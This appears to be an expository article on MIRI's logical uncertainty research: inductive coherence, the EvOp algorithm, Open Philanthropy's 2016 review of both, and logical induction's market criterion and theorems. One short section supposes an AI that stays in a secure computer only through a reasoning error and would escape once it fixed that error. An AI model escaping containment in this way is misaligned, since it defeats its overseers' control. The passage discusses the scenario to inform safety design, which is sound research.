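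Löb's theorem also led to a positive result in these games. In 2014 Bárász and colleagues described programs that read each other's source code before playing. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they find a PA proof that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defect, and let φ be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If PA proves φ, each program will find a suitable proof and cooperate, which makes φ true. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "Prov(φ) → φ", and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. Both programs therefore cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, either program would find no proof and defect. Andrew Critch later extended the idea to programs with limited computing resources.

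### Safety that rests on a mistake

The last argument is that an AI that is safe only because of an error in its reasoning may stop being safe as it improves. An AI that pursues almost any goal will do better if it corrects such errors, so it has an incentive to correct them. For instance, an AI might never try to break out of a secure computer because it wrongly believes that no untested program ever works. Its designers might see years of good behaviour, which would end when the AI learned more about software.

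An adviser had guessed that MIRI held a bolder view, that self-modifying agents would eventually rewrite themselves to fit a good theory of bounded rationality and so it would be safer to build them that way from the start, but was not very convinced by it. Soares called the scenario relatively plausible but not a leading concern. He gave more weight to the simpler point that designers should be wary of any safety measure that works only if the system stays irrational.

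That advice is sensible, and designers can often follow it without a theory, since they don't need mathematics to see that the AI in the example is wrong about software. A theory would help when designers cannot tell whether a system's odd confidence in an unproved claim is a mistake or a reasonable response to limited time. The argument also doesn't imply that every error will be corrected, because a system has a reason to remove the errors that hinder its goals but may never detect the rest.

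### The remaining disagreement

Soares thought that MIRI and Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed about where AI was heading. Both expected that, by default, people would not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. Soares thought they disagreed about how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Soares had in mind a change as large as the one from expert systems, which follow rules that people write by hand, to deep learning.

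The arguments about actions, successors and deterministic programs give good reason to think that a capable AI will face logical uncertainty. They do little to settle either question, because they don't show that the AI will handle this uncertainty dangerously unless someone has a theory of it. To support that claim, MIRI relied mostly on the general view that principled methods are safer, citing precedents such as Shannon's work on chess. An adviser in the Open Philanthropy reviews thought developers would probably have to train systems to reason well instead, and find out by experiment how reliable they were.

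## Two partial solutions and their outside review, 2016

By early 2016 MIRI's researchers had two algorithms that each did part of what a theory of logical uncertainty should do. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) describes two abilities that a good reasoner should have with claims it cannot yet settle. The first is noticing logical relations, so that even before the reasoner can run a program, its probabilities for "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" add up to at most 1. The second is noticing frequencies, so that if each digit makes up about a tenth of the known digits of pi, the reasoner gives about 10% to the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7. MIRI covered the two abilities in separate papers, and each paper's algorithm had only one of them.

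### Noticing logical relations before proving them

An algorithm whose probabilities converge to a coherent assignment can still be useless until it finds a proof. *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, sets a stricter requirement. Let Mₙ(φ) be the probability that an algorithm gives to the sentence φ at stage n, where later stages use more computing time. Ordinary convergence requires Mₙ(φ) to settle down as n grows, for each fixed φ. The stricter requirement applies to a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... and concerns Mₙ(φₙ), the probability of the n-th sentence at the n-th stage. A new sentence comes up at every stage, so the algorithm cannot wait for each proof.

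The four researchers call a sequence quickly computable if some program prints its sentences in order and reaches φₙ within a time polynomial in n. An algorithm is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction:

- Mₙ(⊥) approaches 0.
- Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever the sequence is quickly computable and PA proves that each sentence implies the next.
- Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for every n, PA proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

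Most of the useful properties of inductive coherence follow from the condition on sums. Suppose every φₙ is a theorem. Then exactly one of φₙ, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, so Mₙ(φₙ) + 2Mₙ(⊥) approaches 1, and so does Mₙ(φₙ). This holds even if the shortest proof of φₙ grows faster than exponentially with n. So if a fast program can list true claims about the outputs of long computations, an inductively coherent algorithm will eventually give each claim a probability near 1 by the stage at which it comes up, without running the computation. Similar arguments show that the algorithm gives nearly equal probabilities to sentences that PA proves equivalent, and that its limit is coherent.

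Sequences in which each sentence implies the next are useful for handling infinite lists of mutually exclusive claims, though one outside reviewer of the paper saw no reason to care about such sequences. Let φₙ be "program f outputs n", and let ψₙ be "f outputs a number no greater than n". Each ψₙ implies the next, so Mₙ(ψₙ) converges to some number p. Mₙ(ψₙ₋₁) converges to the same p, because a sequence that alternates between the two would otherwise fail to converge. Exactly one of ψₙ₋₁, φₙ and ¬ψₙ is true. The probabilities of ψₙ₋₁ and ¬ψₙ approach p and 1 − p, so for large n the algorithm gives φₙ a probability near 0 without running f.

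The algorithm that meets this definition approximates the later version of Demski's prior, which draws random programs and accepts or rejects the list of sentences that each one prints. At stage n it draws 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each, runs each string as a program for 2ⁿ steps, and looks for contradictions using proofs of length up to 2ⁿ. Mₙ(φ) is the share of all possible draws in which φ is accepted.

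The algorithm can recognise theorems it has not proved. With enough draws, it almost certainly samples a given short program that prints only theorems. Any earlier list that conflicts with that program's output must also conflict with PA, and at a late enough stage the algorithm finds the contradiction and discards that list. It then accepts everything the program has printed, including sentences whose proofs are far too long for it to find.

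The strings for stage n contain 4ⁿ bits in total, so an exact calculation has to cover 2 to the power 4ⁿ possible draws, or about 10¹⁹ at stage 3 and about 10⁷⁷ at stage 4. The paper does not discuss running time, but a reviewer pointed out that it is double-exponential in n and guessed that any other inductively coherent algorithm would be about as slow.

The definition also doesn't ensure that probabilities match frequencies. It makes the probabilities of the ten possible values of a remote digit of pi add up to nearly 1, but the four researchers acknowledge that there is no reason to expect each to be about 0.1.

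### Learning frequencies when the answers come late

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) treats frequencies as a problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program makes predictions one after another and learns from the results. Each round, the learner predicts the result of a computation and incurs a loss, such as the squared difference between its prediction and the result. It can consult a list of forecasters, often called experts. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the forecaster with the lowest total, and the usual aim is for the average regret per round to approach zero. In this case, though, the results of long computations arrive late, with no limit on the delay.

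A reviewer for Open Philanthropy gave a simple case in which the usual aim can't be achieved. Suppose the result of round n arrives eⁿ rounds later. After T rounds, the learner has seen only about ln T results, which is 13 after a million rounds and 27 after a trillion. Suppose also that two forecasters agree on the first 13 rounds, after which one always predicts 1 and the other always predicts 0. If a hidden coin toss decides which of them is right, the learner can do no better than predict 1/2 and lose 1/4 per round, while one of the forecasters loses nothing. The learner finds out who was right when the result of round 14 arrives, after about 1.2 million rounds. A new toss can then decide a far longer stretch, by the end of which the average regret is back near 1/4, and this can be repeated forever.

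The trouble comes from how fast the delays grow. Quanrud and Khashabi, in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, prove that standard algorithms have a regret of order √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. The average regret over T rounds therefore approaches zero if D grows more slowly than T². Delays that grow like √n meet this condition even though they have no upper limit, but the running times of arbitrary programs can grow too fast to meet it.

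Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor use a similar example to show that regret can be a bad measure of even the best possible forecaster. Suppose one coin toss decides the answer for the first 10 rounds, a second toss decides it for the next 100, a third for the next 1,000 and so on, and the learner sees the answers only at the end of each batch. The best prediction is always 1/2, which loses 1/4 per round. But the latest batch always makes up at least 90% of the rounds so far. If its answers are all 1, always predicting 1 gives an average loss of at most 0.1, and if they are all 0, so does always predicting 0. So at the end of every batch, the best possible forecaster has an average regret of at least 0.15.

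A learner that trusts whichever forecaster has the best total does even worse, because it starts each batch trusting the forecaster that the previous toss favored. An outside reviewer had asked why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, which weights forecasters by their past losses. Soares answered that this method fails in this example, and that making old results count for less does not fix it. Another reviewer objected that the best forecaster's regret does vanish if one averages over the coin tosses before comparing, since always predicting 1 has an expected loss of 1/2 per round. That is correct, but a learner sees only the tosses that actually happen, and they can still mislead it.

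### What EvOp achieves

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor drop regret as a criterion for the paper's own algorithm, EvOp, and rely on a strong assumption instead. A forecaster is Bayes-optimal if each of its predictions has the lowest expected loss given everything revealed so far. The assumption is that the list contains a forecaster that is Bayes-optimal on some subsequence of the rounds, and that the results it predicts almost surely arrive eventually.

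EvOp compares two forecasters only on rounds where they disagree, and it spaces these rounds so that the result of one arrives before the next begins. In the batch example, this allows one comparison per batch, so each toss counts once instead of a million times. The forecaster that always predicts 1 then loses 1/2 per comparison on average, while the one that predicts 1/2 loses 1/4. EvOp scores each forecaster by its worst result against any rival, with a small allowance for bad luck, and copies the one with the best score.

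The proof first shows that a Bayes-optimal forecaster's score almost surely stays bounded, because no rival can keep beating it on independent rounds. It then shows that the score of any forecaster that keeps disagreeing with the Bayes-optimal one by some fixed amount gets worse without limit. EvOp therefore eventually chooses among finitely many forecasters that all converge to the same predictions. On every subsequence for which the list contains a Bayes-optimal forecaster, the difference between EvOp's loss and that forecaster's approaches zero.

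EvOp can converge extremely slowly. In the example with batches, the twentieth comparison comes only after more than 10¹⁹ rounds. The paper's general bound, which holds for a finite list of forecasters, applies the delay function repeatedly, and greater confidence that EvOp has converged requires more applications. If the result of round n arrives by round eⁿ, the successive values starting from 1 are about 2.7, 15, 3.8 million, and a number with more than 1.6 million digits. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor write that calling the bounds "weak" is an understatement. When the rounds consist of arbitrary programs, there is no bound, because some programs never halt.

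The theorem also does not directly address the problem that motivated it, because it is about random results and a program's output is not random. To apply it to programs, the three researchers would need a definition of a sequence that looks random to any efficient forecaster, and they did not know of a satisfactory one. They also had no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities for a claim and its negation to add up to 1.

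### Open Philanthropy's review

Later in 2016, while deciding whether to fund MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked it for what it considered its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. MIRI sent five, including these two papers. The reviewers were Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outsiders, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Two advisers and two outsiders read each of these two papers. Open Philanthropy published all the outside reviews and one adviser's review of each paper, without the reviewers' names.

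The outside reviewers answered questions about novelty, correctness, clarity, how hard the results would be for someone else to derive, and how much they help to explain good reasoning with limited deductive ability. Only the advisers had to say whether the work addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising it was compared with other approaches. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* placed it between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual", and the adviser on *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* hesitated between the same two ratings.

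Two outside reviewers disagreed about how hard the online learning results were to derive. One thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. The other thought an expert such as a postdoctoral researcher would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write the argument up correctly. Open Philanthropy judged most of the work it had reviewed to be technically nontrivial but unimpressive. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its assessment. This was less than the $1.5 million a year it had considered.

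Before seeing any reviews, Soares gave a 20% chance that an outsider would call *Inductive Coherence* good and an 8% chance for the paper on delays. MIRI had warned that, even if it had made real progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the overall ratings are weak evidence about its progress. But the warning doesn't apply to the reviewers' specific objections, which anyone can check against the papers.

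### No assurance at any finite time

Someone who has to decide soon can use Mₙ(φ) only for a small n. An outside reviewer asked what assurance there is that this number is close to its limit, and correctly suspected that no program could determine this. If a program could determine when Mₙ(φ) was within 1/4 of its limit, one could raise n until it was, and so compute a coherent assignment over PA to within 1/4, which no program can do.

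The same reviewer asked what use the limit would be for a sentence independent of PA. The limit then depends on how often random programs happen to assert the sentence, and there is no obvious way to build in what the user already believes.

A reviewer of the paper on delays found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to allow unlimited computing power when studying a problem that exists only because computing power is limited. Soares answered a similar complaint about *Inductive Coherence* by saying that MIRI was starting from ideals such as Solomonoff induction and working towards more feasible methods, not looking for practical algorithms. Solomonoff induction makes predictions by mixing the outputs of all possible programs, and no program can carry it out, so he saw an algorithm that takes double-exponential time as progress. This is a fair defence of the running time but not of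 the lack of assurance, because a user with unlimited computing power would still not know when to stop.

### Perfection versus safety

In comments on *Inductive Coherence* headed "Perfection vs Safety", one adviser objected that perfect reasoning is not the same as safe reasoning. All three conditions in the definition of inductive coherence are about limits, and changing finitely many stages of an algorithm does not affect a limit. Any inductively coherent algorithm would therefore remain inductively coherent if its first 10¹⁰⁰ stages were changed to give probability 1 to "this reactor's control program never fails". So operators who know only that a system is inductively coherent know nothing about how it reasons at the stage when they will use it. The same is true of EvOp's guarantee.

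The adviser did not expect most safety problems to come from flaws in reasoning. Where such flaws did matter, the adviser expected subtle pathologies, like systematic overconfidence, rather than a failure to exploit some pattern. The paper could still have been valuable for the concepts it introduced, but the adviser guessed that a lot of other work in mathematical logic would be about as useful. The adviser wrote that the work would matter more if, for example, computing power were nearly unlimited, or progress were so fast that any forethought would be precious. The adviser also thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result.

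Soares agreed that the perfect can be the enemy of the good, and described the research as using simple mathematical models to fill the most basic gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning. He did not defend the definition as a safety property. His reply seems to concede the objection for these two guarantees. The remaining hope is that the models will teach researchers something they can use elsewhere.

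Another reviewer wanted to see a natural case in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier ones do not. Soares agreed that the lack of one was a weakness of the paper. He offered the example that, unlike Demski's original prior, the new prior gives PA itself a probability above zero. This is an improvement in what the algorithm can learn, but it doesn't provide a sensible probability for any particular claim that someone might want to bet on.

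### What the assumptions assume

The results that arrive early are mostly those of short computations, while the learner has to predict long ones. Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift, and it can ruin a forecast. If 1% of quick programs crash and 30% of slow ones do, a learner that has seen only quick programs will be far too confident that slow ones won't crash. But the mismatch does little harm if the correct model is among those the learner considers. The adviser who reviewed the paper on delays argued that the Bayes-optimal assumption has the same effect. It amounts to assuming that some forecaster on the list does well on both short and long computations, and the adviser thought it already obvious that a learner could then generalise from the short ones to the long ones.

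An outside reviewer questioned why the delays matter if all the computations are of one kind, since the learner will eventually see enough results to estimate the right frequency. If there are several kinds, the reviewer added, the learner needs some information about which kind it is facing, and the set-up provides only the order of events. Soares replied that MIRI had in mind a learner that watches all programs run in parallel and sees reports such as "machine 37 has just halted with output 1". The learner knows each machine's number and when it halts, but has to work out for itself which computations are predictable. He agreed that this is very hard and said the paper needed such strong assumptions for that reason. He still thought the result less trivial than the reviewer did, because EvOp succeeds in the example with batches, where standard methods fail.

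EvOp can choose a good forecaster from a list that already contains an ideal one, a problem that defeats the usual algorithms. But the paper leaves open how to converge on the best available forecaster when none is ideal, which is the situation a real system would be in.

The same outside reviewer found gaps in the first version of the proof. It used an inequality that holds for a fixed number of comparisons, but the number of comparisons was random. This is a serious mistake because choosing when to stop counting can make a fair game look rigged. The proof also didn't show that the observations had the independence it needed. The reviewer suspected that these gaps could be fixed with considerable effort. Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's three authors, then posted clarifications, and MIRI updated the paper. The corrected proof bounds the probability of failure separately for each possible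 number of comparisons and adds up the bounds, much as the reviewer had suggested.

### The most favourable reading

The adviser who was so critical of the paper on delays also gave the best argument in the reviews for studying its subject. After talking to other reviewers, the adviser added that a theory of logical uncertainty might restore some of the guarantees that designers lose when they give a learning system a very expressive set of hypotheses. The argument distinguishes three kinds of error. Model error arises when the truth is not among the system's hypotheses, parameter error when the system has too little data to pick the right one, and computational error when it cannot work out what its hypotheses imply. A very expressive set replaces model error, which is very hard to reason about, with parameter error, which is comparatively easy to handle, and computational error, which is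 hard but perhaps less so than model error.

The adviser thought this was worth exploring, regardless of one's view of MIRI's approach, but neither paper makes much progress on it. The Bayes-optimal assumption presupposes that there is no model error, which the expressive set of hypotheses was supposed to achieve. *Inductive Coherence* gives no estimate of computational error, meaning how wrong the system might be after a given amount of computation, and the bounds for EvOp are too weak to be useful. The adviser named other research that seemed to do more for learning with limited computation, including Christiano's work on online local learning and Steinhardt's on learning with limited memory.

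### A conflict between two methods

Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. He had counted the two as a single result even before the reviews. He found it interesting that the simplest brute-force ways of getting the two abilities did not fit together.

The rough explanation is that the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* accepts or rejects whole lists of definite claims. A random program can print "this digit is a 7", and the algorithm will keep the claim until it finds a contradiction, but it gives no program credit for having been right about a tenth of the time. EvOp gives credit only for past accuracy. It never checks whether one claim implies or excludes another, so it could give a probability of 0.6 both to a claim and to its negation. A reasoner with both abilities would need to reward past accuracy and penalize logical inconsistency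 at the same time.

The adviser who made the objection about perfection and safety also found this conflict more interesting than the definition of inductive coherence, and could imagine it leading to something exciting. MIRI had ended its April announcement by asking whether one algorithm could have both abilities. By September, when Soares answered the reviewers, attempts to combine the two methods had led to logical induction.

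## Logical induction, 2016: the criterion, the algorithm and the theorems

In September 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, which combines the two abilities that MIRI's earlier algorithms had only separately. Both follow from one requirement: if the reasoner's probabilities are treated as prices at which anyone may buy or sell bets on mathematical sentences, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money at limited risk. Yuan calls this a weak "no Dutch book" condition. It rules out only unlimited winnings by bookmakers with limited computing time, so a reasoner can meet it without being logically omniscient.

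### Sentences as shares

Each sentence φ has an imaginary share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A pricing is a computable rule that gives every sentence a price, expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one for each day. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75% on day n and must buy or sell shares of φ that day at 75 cents each.

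A deductive process reveals proved sentences in batches. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before they appear in these sets.

A trader is a sequence of orders, one for each day. The order for day n gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a function of the prices through day n. A trader that sells a share receives its price at once and owes $1 if the sentence is true. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The order costs a net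 $2.47. Once the deductive process has settled the two sentences about 1 + 1, the trader is $1.53 ahead if the conjecture is false and 53 cents ahead if it is true.

A trader is efficiently computable if some program can write out its order for day n in time polynomial in n. The program does not have to estimate whether any sentence is true. For example, a trader can compare the price of φ with that of the equivalent sentence "not not φ", then buy the cheaper one and sell the other.

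### Exploiting a market

The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, and on day n much of that is not yet known. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the shares in every plausible world. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. A world can contradict PA and still be plausible until the deductive process has revealed enough to rule it out. For example, a world may make a statement of the form "for every x" true and one of its instances false, until the process reveals that the statement implies the instance.

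A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash, which may be negative, plus $1 for each share it has bought of a sentence true in that world, minus $1 for each such share it has sold. A trader exploits the market if its net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA cannot prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

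The logical induction criterion is then short:

A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* points out that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial. A stricter limit on the traders, such as linear time, would define a less capable reasoner that might be faster to run.

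### Setting prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm simulates an economy of all the efficient traders and sets each day's prices so that the traders together gain almost nothing.

The algorithm begins by listing the traders. No program can determine in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has written a valid order by then, the trader places it. Otherwise the trader does nothing that day. This list includes every efficient trader.

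Each trader then needs a budget, because one trader's heavy losses could otherwise offset another's profits when the algorithm adds them up. For every whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader with a budget of b dollars. It scales down the copy's orders just enough that it cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world, and it stops the copy once the original trader could have lost that much. If the original never risks as much as b dollars, the copy trades as the original does.

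The algorithm combines these copies into a single trading firm. The copy of the k-th trader with budget b starts trading on day k and has a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the firm places the orders of the first trader's $2 copy at one eighth of their size. The weights shrink so fast that the firm can never lose more than $2. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a budget large enough never to restrict its trades, so that copy's profits would also be unlimited. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of those profits, and its other copies together would lose at most $2, so the firm would exploit the market too. The algorithm therefore only needs to find prices that the firm cannot exploit.

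The firm's order is a formula, so the algorithm can calculate what the firm would buy at any prices before choosing them. Suppose a firm trades in only one sentence and would buy (0.70 − p)/2 shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. We can adjust a trial price by adding the number of shares the firm would buy at that price, keeping the result between 0 and 1. A trial price of 0.40 rises to 0.55, because the firm would buy 0.15 shares. A price of 0.70 stays the same, because the firm would buy nothing. A price that stays the same is called a fixed point. If the firm would buy at every price, the fixed point is 1, and nobody can profit from buying a share for $1. If it would sell at every price, the fixed point is 0, and nobody can profit from selling a share for nothing.

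With many sentences, the firm's demand for one share may depend on the price of another. A fixed point still exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which covers any continuous rule that turns a list of numbers between 0 and 1 into another such list. The exact prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm searches lists of fractions for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, the firm gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is $1. The firm therefore does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does.

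This procedure is extremely slow. To check one list of prices, it may have to consider every combination of truth values for the sentences in the firm's order. For 100 sentences there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and the algorithm repeats this check on one list after another until it finds one that works. Garrabrant and colleagues see logical inductors as an ideal, like Solomonoff induction, and do not intend them for practical use.

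### Sentences about their own price

Brouwer's theorem applies only if each trader's order varies continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in a price causes only a tiny change in the order. Garrabrant and colleagues ensure this by building orders only from prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, maximums and division by numbers that are at least 1.

If traders' strategies didn't have to be continuous in the prices, no market could satisfy the criterion. The pricing algorithm is a program, so PA can express claims about the market's own prices. Let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.50". Suppose a trader could buy one share whenever the price is below 0.50 and sell one share otherwise. If the price is 0.49, χₙ is true and the trader gains 51 cents, and if the price is 0.50, χₙ is false and the trader gains 50 cents. The trader makes at least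 50 cents on each of these sentences at any price.

A continuous trader has to change its orders gradually as the price changes. It might buy a full share at 0.49, half a share at 0.495 and none at 0.50, and sell a full share at 0.51. The algorithm can then set the price at 0.50, where this trader does nothing. In effect, each trader can read prices only to a limited precision.

Let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below p", where p is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n approaches p. If p is 0.80, the prices end up so close to 0.80 that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side they fall on. The 2013 reflection principle dealt with a similar sentence in much the same way, but its proof did not show how to compute the probabilities.

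### Buying theorems at 0.40

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove that it always does. Let φₙ be the sentence "this program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n". PA can prove each φₙ by tracing the program's run step by step, and a fast program can write the sentences out. Suppose the market prices φₙ at 0.40 on day n, and the proof of φₙ appears ten days later.

A trader buys one share of φₙ for 40 cents on each day n. By the end of day 10 it has spent $4.00 and none of its sentences has been proved, so its net worth in the worst plausible world is −$4.00. On day 11 the proof of φ₁ appears, and that share is now worth $1 in every plausible world. From then on the trader always holds ten shares in unproved sentences, which cost $4.00, and makes 60 cents a day on newly proved ones. By day 100 it has made $54.00 on 90 proved sentences, so it would be $50.00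 ahead even if all the unproved ones were false. Its worst-case loss never exceeds $4.00 and its profit has no limit, so it exploits the market.

The same strategy fails if the proofs take longer and longer to appear. Suppose the proof of φₙ appears on day 2ⁿ. By day 65,536 the trader holds 16 shares in proved sentences and 65,520 in unproved ones, and its worst-case net worth is about −$26,198 and falling. It therefore does not exploit the market, even though every sentence it has bought is a theorem.

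Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by limiting the trader to about one unproved share at a time. It buys φ₁ on day 1, φ₂ on day 2, φ₄ on day 4, φ₁₆ on day 16 and φ₆₅₅₃₆ on day 65,536, waiting each time until its previous purchase has been proved. It never risks more than 40 cents, and by day 65,536 it has made $2.40. The next proof will not appear until day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with almost 20,000 digits. But every proof eventually appears and adds another 60 cents, so this trader exploits the market.

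A logical inductor's prices must rise to prevent this. The trading firm includes a copy of the buyer, and the algorithm can keep the price at 0.40 only while other traders sell enough shares to match the buyer's order. Those sellers lose 60 cents a share and eventually reach their budget limits. The price must then rise until the buyer stops buying. Other traders have higher thresholds, such as 0.90, 0.99 or 0.999, and buy at any price below them, which pushes the price towards 1 in the long run.

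The construction also limits how many times the buyer can succeed. The firm gains less than $1 in total, and its other copies lose at most $2, so the firm receives less than $3 from the buyer's copy. If the buyer is k-th on the list, its $1 copy has a weight of 2^(−k−1), so it can complete at most about 10 × 2ᵏ purchases at 0.40. For the twentieth trader, the limit is about ten million. But if the list orders programs by length, a typical 100-bit program is about 2¹⁰⁰th on the list, and its limit has more than 10²⁹ digits. These limits do not include the waiting time between purchases.

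### Selling digit claims at 0.30

Let φₙ be the claim that a particular digit of pi is 7, where the digit's position grows extremely fast with n. PA can settle each claim, but only by a very long calculation. Suppose 10% of the claims are true, no efficient method can pick out those more likely to be true, and the market keeps pricing them at 0.30.

A trader sells one share for 30 cents, waits until the deductive process settles the claim, and then sells a share of a later claim. If the digit is not a 7, the trader keeps the 30 cents. If it is, the trader pays out $1, for a net loss of 70 cents. The average gain per claim is 0.9 × $0.30 − 0.1 × $0.70, or 20 cents. After 1,000 settled claims, about 100 of them true, the trader has received $300 and paid out about $100, for a profit of about $200. The trader can lose at most 70 cents of that on the one claim still open.

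Unlike the buyer of theorems, this trader can lose money at first. If the first five digits are all 7s, it loses $3.50, and a longer run would lose more. But if the frequency of true claims among those it sells approaches 10%, it eventually stays below 20%. From then on, the trader's total profit is at least 10 cents per settled claim. Its losses therefore have a maximum, although it may be impossible to calculate in advance. The calculation isn't needed, because the firm includes copies of the trader with every budget, and one of those budgets is large enough.

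Sellers like this one push the price down. If it falls too far, buying becomes profitable, since a share bought at 0.04 gains 6 cents on average. The price of φₙ on day n therefore approaches 0.10. Once the deductive process settles a particular claim, its price goes to 0 or 1.

### What happens to prices in the limit

The convergence theorem states that the price of every sentence φ approaches a limit, P∞(φ). The idea behind it is that a trader can exploit any price that never converges. If the price of φ kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, making at least 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share.

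The limiting prices are also coherent over PA. If the limiting price of a theorem were 0.95, a trader could wait for its proof and then buy one share every day, gaining about 5 cents on each. Similar traders enforce the other laws of probability. Demski's 2012 prior already had a computable approximation with a coherent limit, so this theorem adds little on its own.

The criterion also doesn't guarantee that prices are coherent on any particular day. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a market prices "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01 on day 17. The usual formula for the probability of φ given ψ would then give 1,200%, so they cap it at 100%. With this cap, they prove that conditioning a logical inductor over PA on a sentence ψ gives a logical inductor over PA with ψ as an extra axiom.

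By the non-dogmatism theorem, the limiting price of φ is above 0 if PA does not refute φ, and below 1 if PA does not prove φ. A sentence that PA never settles therefore has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of φ approached 0. A trader that started with $1 could spend up to 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 1/2, up to 25 cents on another when it fell below 1/4, and so on, accumulating an unlimited number of shares for at most $1. If PA never refutes φ, those shares all have value in some plausible world where φ is true, so the trader would exploit the market even if PA never proved φ.

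A stronger version covers theories with infinitely many axioms. If a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with PA, the limiting prices give the whole set a probability above 0. Demski's original prior had trouble with this requirement.

Non-dogmatism applies only in the limit. If every price in a logical inductor is set to 0 on day 23, the result is still a logical inductor, because one day of bad prices can give a trader only a finite profit. A logical inductor may therefore be certain of a falsehood on any particular day.

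Non-dogmatism also helps to show that no program can compute how long convergence will take. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence φ and any margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. Then one could decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin ε and a day after the computed one on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1 by non-dogmatism, so only the second succeeds. But no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem of PA, so the supposed program cannot exist.

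### Getting the n-th sentence right by day n

The most useful theorems are about Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the n-th sentence on the n-th day. The provability induction theorem states that if a program can write out a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If the price kept returning to 0.40, a trader could keep buying the theorems at that price and profit without limit as they were proved, which the criterion forbids. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting later ones before he could verify them.

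"Logical Induction" describes such learning as "timely", but this means only that, for large enough n, the price of φₙ is approximately right by day n. The prices may take arbitrarily long to reach any given level of accuracy and stay there. A user cannot tell from the price of a single theorem on day n whether the market has learned the pattern yet.

The theorem also applies to programs that might crash, such as the earlier program that checks every PA proof in turn and crashes if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the market's price on day n for "this program crashes within f(n) steps" approaches 0 as n grows. But PA cannot prove that the program never crashes, so the limiting price of "this program never crashes" stays below 1.

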